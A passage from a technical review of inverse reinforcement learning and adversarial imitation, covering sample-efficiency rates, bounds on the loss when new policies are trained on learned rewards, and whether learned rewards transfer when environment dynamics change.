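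A single choice between two actions shows where the rate comes from. If the first action has reward θ, the second has reward 0 and β = 1, the soft-optimal policy picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The first action's frequency in n demonstrations estimates this probability with an error of order 1/√n. For small errors the KL divergence is quadratic in the error, so it averages about 1/(2n). The general proof shows that the curvature of the min-max loss changes slowly enough near the solution for the same reasoning to work over many steps.

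The bound on the imitation gap shrinks more slowly than the KL divergence as demonstrations are added. With ten features, 1,000 demonstrations and deterministic dynamics, the expected KL divergence is about 10/2,000 = 0.005. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected total variation between the two distributions of runs is then at most about 0.05, so the expected imitation gap is at most about 5% of the range of possible total rewards. Four times as many demonstrations would divide the KL divergence by four but only halve this bound.

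### Starting from a cloned reward

Cloning can also provide the initial reward for adversarial training. Designers have often started this training from a cloned policy, with disappointing results. Orsini and colleagues saw the policy deteriorate quickly at the start because it was trained on the output of a randomly initialised critic.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probabilities of the cloned policy as the initial reward. A soft-optimal expert's log-probabilities differ from the true reward only by potential shaping, so the cloned policy provides a usable approximate reward without further training.

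In Xu and colleagues' analysis of finite tasks, the error from the initial reward falls to order 1/(KN) for K rounds of training and N demonstrations. The constant can be very large if the cloned policy often visits states that the expert rarely visits. The bound on the imitation gap also contains a term of order 1/√N that pretraining does not reduce, so pretraining reduces the amount of interaction needed but not the number of demonstrations. On eight simulated control tasks, the method learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial algorithms, while pretraining the policy alone was hardly better than no pretraining. Xu and colleagues ran each algorithm with only three random seeds.

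### What reward learning adds to cloning

The table gives the number of demonstrations and episodes of interaction needed to bring each criterion down to ε. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the effects of task length and model size. For min-max IRL, the KL criterion is the excess over the best reward in the class.

| Method | Expert | Criterion | Demonstrations | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
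| Cloning | Deterministic | Imitation gap | 1/ε | None |
| Cloning | Random | Imitation gap | 1/ε² | None |
| Min-max IRL, linear rewards | Random | KL between runs | 1/ε | Known dynamics |
| Min-max IRL, true reward in linear class | Random | Imitation gap | 1/ε² | Known dynamics |
| OPT-AIL, MB-AIL | Random | Imitation gap | 1/ε² | 1/ε² episodes |
| Dually Regularized AIL | Random | Regularised gap | 1/ε | 1/ε episodes |

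Learning a reward does not generally give a faster rate than cloning. Both need about 1/ε² demonstrations from a stochastic expert to reach an imitation gap of ε. The KL result also has a counterpart for cloning. With a suitable policy class built from d features, cloning has an error of order d/n, measured by a related distance between runs.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler to describe. Suppose an expert walks through a maze with 1,000 junctions towards an exit. The reward may need only one feature, whether the walker has reached the exit, and an algorithm with a map can work out the right turn at junctions that no demonstration passed. A cloned policy with a separate entry for each junction needs demonstrations that cover all of them. Cloning has the advantage for a driver who always keeps right out of habit, because that policy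 is a single rule, while a reward class built from speed and collisions may contain nothing that explains it.

Knowing the dynamics can matter more than the rate. If the true reward is in the class, the bound based on Δₙ requires the algorithm only to estimate the averages those rewards depend on, not to reproduce the expert's runs in detail. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the bound can therefore stay useful in the continuous-control tasks of Simchowitz and colleagues, where ordinary cloning's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

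## Training a new policy on the learned reward

McKinney and colleagues point out that a user may want to train a new policy on a learned reward with a stronger reinforcement-learning algorithm or a different network. The user freezes the reward, starts from a random policy and trains until the return under the learned reward stops rising. The environment is unchanged, but the new policy visits states that neither the expert nor the old learner visited, and its training never compares its occupancy measure with the expert's.

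### A bound on the shortfall

Let r be the learned reward, R the true one and e = R − r the error. The new policy has occupancy measure ρ_N, and its shortfall is the expert's true return minus its own. Substituting R = r + e into the formula for the imitation gap gives

shortfall = 1/(1 − γ) × { Σ (ρ_E − ρ_N) r + Σ (ρ_E − ρ_N) e }.

The first sum is the expert's lead in learned reward. If the new policy is optimal for r, this lead cannot be positive, so

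shortfall ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × { Σ ρ_E e − Σ ρ_N e }.

If training stops early, the bound grows by whatever learned return the new policy still lacks compared with the expert.

Suppose the road has a lay-by where a driver can pull in and stay. The true reward is 1 for each step on the road and 0 elsewhere. The learned reward is correct on the road and in the ditch, but it is 1.2 in the lay-by because no data covered it. With γ = 0.9, the best policy for the learned reward pulls in at once and spends 10% of its discounted time on the road and 90% in the lay-by. Its learned return is 11.8, compared with the expert's 10, and its true return is 1. The error is −1.2 in the lay-by and 0 elsewhere, so the bound on the shortfall in true return is 0.9 × 1.2/0.1 = 10.8. The shortfall is 9, which is 1.8 below the bound because the new policy's learned return is 1.8 higher than the expert's.

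Constant errors and potential-shaping errors are harmless because they cancel. We can therefore add any constant or shaping term to r and use the resulting e that gives the tightest bound.

### Three versions of the bound

If e always lies between −M and M, the difference between its two averages is at most 2M times the total variation distance, so

shortfall ≤ 2M × TV(ρ_E, ρ_N)/(1 − γ).

If e is L-Lipschitz, the definition of the Wasserstein distance gives

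shortfall ≤ L × W1(ρ_E, ρ_N)/(1 − γ).

The remaining version uses the mean squared error on the expert's data. Multiply and divide each term by √ρ_E, then apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

Σ (ρ_E − ρ_N) e = Σ [√ρ_E e] × [(ρ_E − ρ_N)/√ρ_E] ≤ √(Σ ρ_E e²) × √χ²(ρ_N‖ρ_E),

where χ²(ρ_N‖ρ_E) = Σ (ρ_N − ρ_E)²/ρ_E. Dividing by 1 − γ gives the bound. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same step to analyse rewards that only approximate a designer's goal.

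The table applies these versions to the lay-by. It compares states only and places the lay-by 0.2 from the road, on the side away from the ditch. The chi-squared distance is infinite if the expert never uses the lay-by, so the last row assumes that the expert spends 0.1% of its time there.

| Version | Size of the error | Distance to the new policy | Shortfall at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded error | M = 1.2 | TV = 0.9 | 21.6 |
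| Bounded error, after adding a constant to r | M = 0.6 | TV = 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Lipschitz error | L = 6 | W1 = 0.18 | 10.8 |
| Mean squared error | Root mean square = 0.038 | √χ² = 28.4 | 10.8 |

A user cannot compute M or L from the demonstrations, because both describe how the learned reward differs from the true reward, which nobody has observed. The user can measure the critic's own range and slope, but these are not enough. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most TV/(1 − γ) for any new policy, including one trained on a random reward. The bounded version improves on this only if M is below ½. Similarly, if the true reward is K-Lipschitz, the shortfall is at most K × W1/(1 − γ) whatever the learned reward is. The Lipschitz version improves on this only if L is below K, so the learned reward has to rise and fall roughly where the true one does. A user who knows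 only that the critic is 1-Lipschitz can conclude only that L ≤ K + 1.

The mean squared error has the same problem in imitation learning, since measuring it requires true rewards for the expert's states. Experimenters have these in simulation, but an imitation learner does not.

### Small errors on the data, large losses

In the last row of the table, the mean squared error is only 0.0014, yet the new policy loses nine tenths of the expert's return. If the expert spent a smaller share q of its time in the lay-by, the mean squared error would be 1.44q, but the loss would stay close to 9. So no fixed level of error on the data guarantees a small loss in every task.

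If q = 0.001 and the learned reward depends only on the car's location, a mean squared error below about 0.001 ensures that the reward does not rate the lay-by above the road. But this threshold shrinks with q, and it is zero for places the expert never visits.

Collecting more data from the same behaviour may barely reduce the regret, which is the loss from optimising the flawed reward. In simulations for *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), only one in a hundred labels drawn from the original model's behaviour fell on a bad state, and the regret stayed at or near its initial level at every labelling budget. Sampling rare bad states more often removed nearly all the regret with 64 labels.

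A reward can also be wrong away from the data without harming the policy trained on it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted networks to the true rewards along an expert's path in small grid worlds. One network closely matched the true reward on those transitions although it computed something different. Adding a second goal block, which was absent from the original data, distorted a network's output, but a policy trained on that output still performed well. The bound allows for such cases because it only limits how large the loss can be.

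### What critics do away from the data

GAIL's ideal classifier assigns each state-action pair a value that depends only on how much time the expert and the learner spend there. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets*, show that image-generating networks with unrestricted critics also value each point independently of the others. At a point that neither distribution covers, the value does not affect the critic's score, so every permitted value is equally good. In practice, the value there depends on the network's architecture and starting weights.

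A new policy searches for the highest of these arbitrary values. Suppose there are 100 unvisited states with a true reward of 0, and the learned rewards there have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest learned reward in these states averages about 1.25, which exceeds the road's reward of 1. Averaging five independently trained critics reduces it to about 0.56, and the road is usually the better choice again.

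McKinney and colleagues observed this effect in a grid with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The policies trained during reward learning mostly stayed inside, so the data barely covered the outer room, and individual reward networks produced spuriously high values there. Some of the new policies trained on these networks did better than the original policies, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The ensemble made hardly any difference to the original policies, so evaluating only those would have missed its benefit.

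These results come close to confirming the mechanism behind the bound, because the experimenters could see the error in each state and solve for the soft-optimal policy exactly. The rewards came from preferences between pieces of behaviour, not from demonstrations, but the algebra is the same.

A Lipschitz critic has less freedom. If it takes values f(xᵢ) at the sample points xᵢ and is L-Lipschitz, then at any other point x its value must lie between

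maxᵢ [f(xᵢ) − L d(x,xᵢ)] and minᵢ [f(xᵢ) + L d(x,xᵢ)].

These limits are the McShane-Whitney extensions, and both are L-Lipschitz. *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (2026) uses the difference between them to measure how strongly the data constrain a prediction. The difference is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest sample.

In the earlier example on the line, the samples were at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and f(x) = x was an optimal critic. For any 1-Lipschitz critic with the same values at those points, its value at position 3.1 must be between 2.9 and 3.1, but at position 10 it can be anything from −4 to 10. The constraint therefore gives a new policy less protection the farther it travels from the data.

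The protection also depends on how training enforces the constraint. The critic form of W1 remains exact if the constraint applies only between learner and expert points, but Zhou, Liang and colleagues show that such a critic need not be defined elsewhere. WAIL's penalty covers only those pairs, so its critic's values away from the data again depend on the network.

Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, study a Lipschitz version of the KL divergence as the Lipschitz constant L increases. When L is small, the best critic must give similar values to nearby real and generated points. As L grows, this restriction weakens and the critic approaches the unrestricted one. They suggest starting with a small L and raising it as the two distributions get closer. This may suit a learner in training, but a user who wants to keep the final critic would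 get the least constrained one.

Penalising the critic's Lipschitz constant has a different drawback for retraining. Zhou, Liang and colleagues prove that with such a penalty the only equilibrium is an exact match with a constant critic, which is as uninformative as GAIL's critic at a match. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that a data-efficient version of GAIL needs a locally Lipschitz reward to perform well. Their argument is about the policy trained alongside the critic, not a new policy trained on it later.

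### Telling a wrong reward from a failed search

A new policy can fail because the learned reward is wrong or because the training algorithm did not find a policy that maximises it. The equation for the shortfall gives a simple way to distinguish these causes. If the new policy receives more learned reward than the expert but less true reward, the learned reward is at fault. If it receives less learned reward than the expert, the training algorithm is at least partly at fault. Most retraining studies emphasise the true return, which is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

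Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, designed their algorithm to produce a reward that lasts. It compares state occupancies with an f-divergence and changes the reward's parameters θ to reduce that divergence directly. Each round trains a soft-optimal policy on the current reward and then uses the gradient

1/(βT) × Cov( Σₜ h(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) ),

where ρ_θ is the policy's state occupancy, the covariance is over the policy's runs, and h is a decreasing function that depends on the chosen divergence. Following this gradient downhill raises the reward along runs whose states are more typical of the expert. The policy and the reward it maximises improve together, so at convergence the policy should be soft-optimal for the reward that f-IRL returns.

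Ni and colleagues then froze the rewards learned from one demonstration and trained new policies with them to convergence. The table gives returns as a percentage of the expert's. The f-IRL figures are averages over three divergences, and MaxEnt IRL is the older maximum-entropy method.

| Task | f-IRL, original policy | f-IRL, new policy | MaxEnt IRL, original policy | MaxEnt IRL, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
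| Hopper | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Walker2d | 89 | 88 | 88 | 92 |
| HalfCheetah | 94 | 102 | 95 | 96 |
| Ant | 74 | 82 | 54 | 79 |

The new policies did about as well as the originals or better, which is good evidence that both methods produce reusable rewards. The comparison with adversarial rewards is weaker. A new policy trained on AIRL's frozen reward earned −3% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah, but the policy trained alongside that reward had reached only 19%. Ni and colleagues did not retrain on AIRL's rewards for the other robots, where its original policies had failed almost completely. They also state that GAIL's reward cannot train a new policy, but they did not include it in their retraining comparison.

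*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tested GAIL-style rewards using 100 expert trajectories for each task. New policies trained on the final critic, in the same environment that had produced the demonstrations, had a negative return on Ant and stopped improving well short of the expert on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. The implementation penalised steep gradients in the critic, but this was apparently not enough to make the reward reusable.

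Sapora, Swamy and colleagues changed the training in three main ways, and they call the result IRL++:

- The critic trains on trajectories from all past policies, so it does not lose what it learned about earlier mistakes.
- Five critics train on data from five different policies, and the reward is their average.
- The learner occasionally restarts from random weights, less often as training continues, so the critics also see the states that a beginner visits.

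All three broaden the data used to learn the reward, which should reduce its error where a new policy goes. Retraining on the resulting rewards worked much better. These results are consistent with the bound but do not confirm it, because the experimenters did not measure the error away from the data, and they suggest that the failed policies may have been stuck in local optima.

Even with IRL++, learning on Walker and Ant was slow. EvIL therefore adds a shaping term to make the best policy easier to find. It evolves this term over 300 generations of 64 candidates, training policies with each candidate and keeping changes that make the return under the learned reward rise faster. New policies trained with the shaping term matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. Since shaping left the ranking of policies unchanged, these gains suggest that some of the remaining difficulty was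 in finding the best policy. The retraining is worthwhile only if it can run in a simulator that takes little compute.

### Rewards trained by their consequences

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) judge a reward by the policy it trains. Each round updates the policy with one step of reinforcement learning on the current reward, then measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's on the demonstrations. The algorithm differentiates this cloning error through the policy update to find how to change the reward. The expert's actions affect the policy only through the reward.

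In one test, a point moves across a plane towards a goal at the centre. The test uses four demonstrations of five steps each. Szot and colleagues trained new policies on the frozen rewards, first from the original starting area and then from starting points outside it. The table gives the final squared distance from the goal, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Original policy | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
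|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact MaxEnt IRL | None | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning, which estimates the maximum-entropy objective from samples, is the clearest example of why the original policy is a poor test of a reward. Its original policy reached the goal almost perfectly, but a new policy trained on the learned reward started in the same area and ended far from the goal. The results for new starting positions are noisier. AIRL's average of 0.53 has a standard error of 0.78, so three seeds are too few to establish how much worse its reward is than BC-IRL's.

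Maps of the rewards explain the difference. BC-IRL's reward rises smoothly towards the goal from everywhere in the plane. AIRL's reward is high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere, so a policy that starts away from those paths gets little guidance. But with three times as much training, a new policy on AIRL's reward reached a distance of 0.08. The earlier failure was therefore mostly a failure of search, which the bound for an optimal policy does not explain.

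More training can make the new policy worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* found this in its glucose-monitoring task when the new policy was trained for longer, and recommends retraining for only as many steps as were used while repairing the reward. McKinney and colleagues found a related problem on HalfCheetah. When they trained the policy that supplied the data for eight million steps instead of one million, with the same number of preference comparisons, that policy improved, but new policies trained on the resulting reward got worse. They suspect that the better policy supplied too few examples of poor and mediocre behaviour for the reward to guide an untrained policy.

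Szot and colleagues also trained a seven-jointed arm to reach targets, using 100 demonstrations with targets inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides. New policies trained on the same range of targets had a success rate of 100% with BC-IRL's reward and 96% with AIRL's. With a 55-centimetre cube, the rates fell to 76% and 34%. AIRL's original policy succeeded 38% of the time on the larger cube without retraining, so training a new policy on AIRL's reward brought no improvement there. These results fit the idea that a learned reward becomes less reliable as a new policy moves away from the data, but the wider range of targets also made the task harder.

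*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to measuring how quickly returns fall as time outside the original data increases, although it changed the dynamics. Returns for IQ-Learn and one other method fell by about 17 percentage points for each additional 10% of time outside that data.

### Rewards written as code

Writing the reward as a short program is another way to limit what it does in unfamiliar states. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes candidate rewards in Python from expert and random trajectories. An evolutionary search evaluates each program with AIRL's classifier objective and prompts the language model to improve programs, using examples of states they scored wrongly. On simulated robots, the algorithm also trains policies on the best program and adds their trajectories to the negative examples, so the search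 can revise the reward if a policy exploits it.

On BabyAI, a set of maze tasks with instructions such as opening a particular door, GRACE used eight expert trajectories per task. It used no data from policies trained on the reward, so a policy trained on the finished reward program was a new one. That policy succeeded 92% of the time in the multi-task test, compared with 95% for a policy trained on the true reward and 31% for GAIL, which had 2,000 expert trajectories per task. On a task that involves opening a matching door, GRACE's success rate was 35%, compared with 79% for training on the true reward.

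Results on the robots were closer. The table gives average returns over five seeds. GPT-4o wrote GRACE's programs, and GAIL and AIRL used 200 demonstrations.

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid. They do not report freezing GAIL's critic and training a new policy on it, so the table compares complete imitation methods rather than how reusable their rewards are.

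When the reward is a program, a person can read how it scores states outside the data, an advantage that the bound does not measure. The policy can still have trouble learning from that reward. On a task with two doors, an early program left the policy stuck in a local optimum, and training succeeded only after the language model reshaped the reward to rise steadily along the expert's path.

Newer work has also produced rewards that still work when a new policy is trained on them. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers a reward without adversarial training and reports competitive policies on maze and kitchen tasks. In *IR³* (2026), a language model retrained on a reconstructed reward kept 96–99% of the original alignment gains.

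### Penalising distance in occupancy

The bound shrinks if the error is smaller or if the new policy stays closer to the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues focus on the distance between policies. They study proxy rewards, which designers use in place of the true reward, and assume that the proxy has a correlation c > 0 with the true reward on the states and actions of some base policy. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

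Write A and Ã for the new policy's gains over the base policy in average true and proxy reward per step, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

A ≥ (1/c) × [ Ã − √((1 − c²) χ²(ρ_N‖ρ_base)) ].

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved. This suggests maximising the proxy return minus a penalty on the square root of the chi-squared distance, with a weaker penalty for a better proxy. The algorithm estimates the distance with a GAIL-style classifier. The penalty keeps the policy near familiar behaviour while it maximises the proxy return.

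The more common practice is to penalise differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of that kind can guarantee an improvement in general, because small changes in action can add up. In their glucose-monitoring example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

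The penalties were compared in several simulations, most with hand-written proxy rewards. In traffic control, for example, the proxy was average speed, and an unpenalised policy raised it by blocking the on-ramps so that cars on the motorway could move freely. The table gives the median true return over five seeds for chi-squared penalties on actions and on state-action occupancy.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
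|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalising occupancy worked better than penalising actions in all four tasks, and in two of them the action penalty did not improve on the base policy. Of the experiments on larger tasks, these come closest to confirming the chi-squared version, because Laidlaw and colleagues varied how far the policy could move and measured the effect on the true return. However, they tested the remedy that the theory recommends, not whether the bound correctly predicts the size of the loss. The table also reports the best penalty strength for each method, which a user without the true reward would have to choose another way.

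The penalty limits improvement as well as damage. If better behaviour requires a state that the base policy never visits, the chi-squared distance is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. In the pandemic task, the penalised policy still fell far short of what training on the true reward could achieve.

For imitation, the natural base policy is the expert. Retraining with this penalty therefore requires the demonstrations as well as the learned reward, and the new policy is again trained to match the expert's occupancy measure. The reward can help guide the search or rank policies close to the expert, but much of the protection comes from the matching.

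## Using the learned reward under different dynamics

Two rewards explain the road expert equally well: "being on the road earns 1" and "giving the command to go straight while on the road earns 1". Suppose a mechanic miswires the car, so that the command to go straight puts it in the ditch and the command to swerve keeps it on the road. A policy trained on the first reward learns to swerve at every step and has a true return of 10. A policy trained on the second still gives the command to go straight, so it earns 1 for its only step on the road and then stays in the ditch.

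More demonstrations in the original car would not help, because maximising either reward there reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. The previous section's bound on the shortfall does not help either, because it compares policies within one environment. Learning a reward that still works after the dynamics change requires either an assumption about the reward's form or demonstrations from more than one environment.

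### What one environment cannot reveal

The two rewards differ by potential shaping and a change of scale. The table uses the shaping term γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state and Φ is 1 on the road and 0 in the ditch.

| | Road, straight | Road, swerve | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being on the road earns 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaping term, original car | −0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
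| Shaping term, miswired car | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The sum is 0.9 times the reward for driving straight. In the original car, it ranks all policies in the same order as the reward for being on the road. In the miswired car, the same Φ produces a different shaping term, so the shaping term in the old sum no longer cancels. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) argue more generally in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a shaped reward that yields the right optimal policy in one environment can yield the wrong one in another.

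For given transition probabilities P, the possible shaping terms form a linear space with one dimension per state. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls this space U_P and describes it as perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures. The flow constraint gives a shaping term the same average under every occupancy measure, so it cannot be detected by comparing policies in that environment. If the reward is defined on state-action pairs, a soft-optimal expert's policy determines it up to a shaping term.

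A reward that also depends on the next state is even more ambiguous, because only its average over the possible next states affects the expected return. On the icy road, going straight keeps the car on the road nine times in ten. A reward of 1 for each straight step that stays on the road and 0 for a skid averages 0.9 per straight step, and so does a reward of 9 for each skid and 0 for staying on the road. The expert's behaviour on ice fits both equally well, but on a dry road, where the car doesn't skid, the second gives no reward for going straight.

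Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this redistribution over next states. They prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward only up to shaping and redistribution. This ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, because all the rewards consistent with the policy rank policies identically there.

### An impossibility theorem

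In a new environment, the candidate rewards can rank policies completely differently. Skalse and Abate measure this difference with a distance that is unaffected by shaping, redistribution and scale. It runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss from optimising one reward instead of the other.

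Their theorem assumes that redistribution does not change the expert's behaviour, which is true of both optimal and soft-optimal experts. Under this assumption, if the transition rules differ between demonstration and use, even in a single state, the rewards that explain the expert include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

The ice example shows how a small change in the dynamics can matter so much. We can add 9X to the true reward for each skid and subtract X for each straight step that stays on the road. If the car skids 10% of the time, the addition averages zero, so it cannot affect the expert. If slightly worse ice raises that to 11%, the addition averages 0.1X per straight step. That is a bonus of 10 when X = 100, ten times the true reward for being on the road, and a penalty of 10 when X = −100. Any smaller change in the dynamics would have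 the same effect if X were large enough.

Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid where moves often slip diagonally. Two reward functions both give an average reward of 1 for moving right on this grid, but once the slipping stops, one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left.

They prove a similar result for a change of discount factor. Suppose a detour takes two steps, and we add 90 to the reward for the first step and subtract 100 from the reward for the second. With γ = 0.9 the two changes cancel. With γ = 0.95 they make the detour worth 5 less, and scaling up both changes would make this difference as large as we like.

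The theorem describes a worst case. It places no limit on the size of the rewards and assumes nothing about which candidate an algorithm will return, though few algorithms would return a reward as extreme as the 900 for skidding. Skalse and Abate discuss how to avoid the result by restricting the rewards. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible and the theorem about changed dynamics no longer applies. Shaping is still possible, though, and it was enough by itself to put the miswired car in the ditch. They also sketch a probabilistic version, in which the learned reward may transfer with high probability if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm is biased towards simple rewards. In both cases, transfer depends on an assumption about the reward that we cannot test using demonstrations from one environment.

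### AIRL and rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues, who introduced AIRL, assumed that the reward depends only on the state. They designed the variant of AIRL that splits the learned function f into a state-only reward g and a shaping term built from h. After training, the user keeps g and discards h.

The unsplit f converges to the log-probabilities of the expert's actions, so it scores each action by whether it was right in the original environment. Fu and colleagues therefore call it entangled with the dynamics. In the miswired car, it would favour driving into the ditch. They call a reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered.

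The restriction works in the road example because a reward that depends only on the state must give the same reward for going straight and swerving on the road. In the original car, the shaping term meets this condition only if Φ is the same on the road and in the ditch, in which case it adds the same constant everywhere. A state-only reward that makes a soft-optimal expert's policy optimal is therefore correct up to a constant, and it would make the miswired car swerve.

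In general, Fu and colleagues also need the dynamics to be decomposable, meaning that a function of the current state and a function of the next state can be recovered from their sum. This condition fails, for example, if a driver alternates between morning and afternoon trips and chooses only the route. With γ = 0.9, we could subtract 1 from the reward for every morning state and add 0.9 to the reward for every afternoon state. The changes telescope whatever routes the driver takes, and the reward still depends only on the state. But if a new timetable allows two afternoon trips in a row, a policy trained on this reward may choose extra afternoon trips for the spurious bonus. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay where it is satisfies the condition, provided every state is reachable from every other.

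The separation also requires deterministic dynamics and a true reward that does not depend on actions. If the expert never honks because the true reward penalizes honking, g cannot represent that penalty.

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. The state-only version recovered it. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) describes the two larger tests. In one, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run forward, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled two of its legs, making those joints about 150 times harder to move. In the other, an agent learned to reach a goal by going around the left side of a wall, and then had to go around the right side. In both tests, a policy had to learn the new task from the old reward, without new demonstrations.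 Fu and colleagues report optimal or nearly optimal behaviour with state-only rewards, while GAIL and methods that ignored shaping failed.

Arnob points out that, in these results, the version of AIRL that imitated best failed the transfer tasks. Its reward depended on actions as well as states. The state-only version transferred but imitated poorly, so a good imitation score was no evidence that the reward would transfer. Arnob's own version of AIRL, which reuses old data, imitated best with a state-only reward and used the same configuration for transfer.

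Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite several later studies that found poor transfer and attributed it to either the decomposability condition or gaps in the proof. Zhang and colleagues defend AIRL and attribute the poor transfer to the reinforcement-learning algorithms. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that trains only on the current policy's runs, because this makes reward learning more stable, and training the new policy with one that reuses old data, because this is more efficient.

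Their defence replaces decomposability with a condition on the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the optimal policy. This matrix minus the identity must have rank one less than the number of states. They show that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy this condition. But the alternating driver also satisfies it if the best routes form a single repeating cycle, and that driver's reward is still ambiguous, so the condition does not seem to be sufficient. The random matrices also differ from most physical tasks because they allow almost any state to follow any other, whereas a robot can reach only nearby positions in one step. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to environments with some known obstacles, which only partly addresses this difference.

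### Transfer from two experts

Demonstrations from a second environment can replace the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. In the road example, the shaping spaces of the original and miswired cars share only the constants, so we could determine the reward up to a constant if we knew exactly how a soft-optimal expert drives each car. Earlier work expressed the requirement that the two spaces share only the constants as a rank condition on the two sets of transition probabilities.

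Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition is not enough when we have only demonstrations. In their two-state example, the true reward is 1 in the second state. Actions have no effect on where the agent goes in the first expert's version of the environment, and in the second expert's version one action has a tiny effect β in one state. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but the exact opposite of the true reward explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. A policy trained on this opposite reward does badly in an environment where actions matter.

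They replace the yes-or-no condition with principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines or planes to spaces of any dimension. The first principal angle between two shaping spaces is always zero because both contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and it measures how clearly rewards can be told apart using the two environments.

Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Then a policy that is optimal for that reward is within

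ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

of optimal for the true reward in any environment with the same states and actions. Here η describes the curvature of the entropy bonus, and σ measures how strongly changes in the reward affect behaviour. The theorem also assumes that every policy spends at least some minimum share of its time in each state.

With only one expert, the learned reward transfers to a similar environment. If θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one, the loss is at most

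(2/η) × max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) },

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the algorithm is allowed to return. More demonstrations reduce only the term with ε̂. This bound also explains why the theorem is compatible with the impossibility result. The argument with X requires rewards of unlimited size, and here D limits them.

The table compares the original car on a dry road with the two altered environments. With two states, the second principal angle is also the largest.

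| Second environment | Angle | sin²(θ_max), for one expert | 1/sin²(θ₂/2), for two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy road | 5° | 0.008 | 476 |
| Miswired car | 82° | 0.98 | 2.3 |

So a reward learned on the dry road should transfer well to the icy one. For the same reason, an expert on ice provides little new information about the reward. Experts on dry and icy roads would give the same guarantee as experts in the two cars only if the learned reward explained the experts about 200 times more precisely, assuming the other constants stayed the same.

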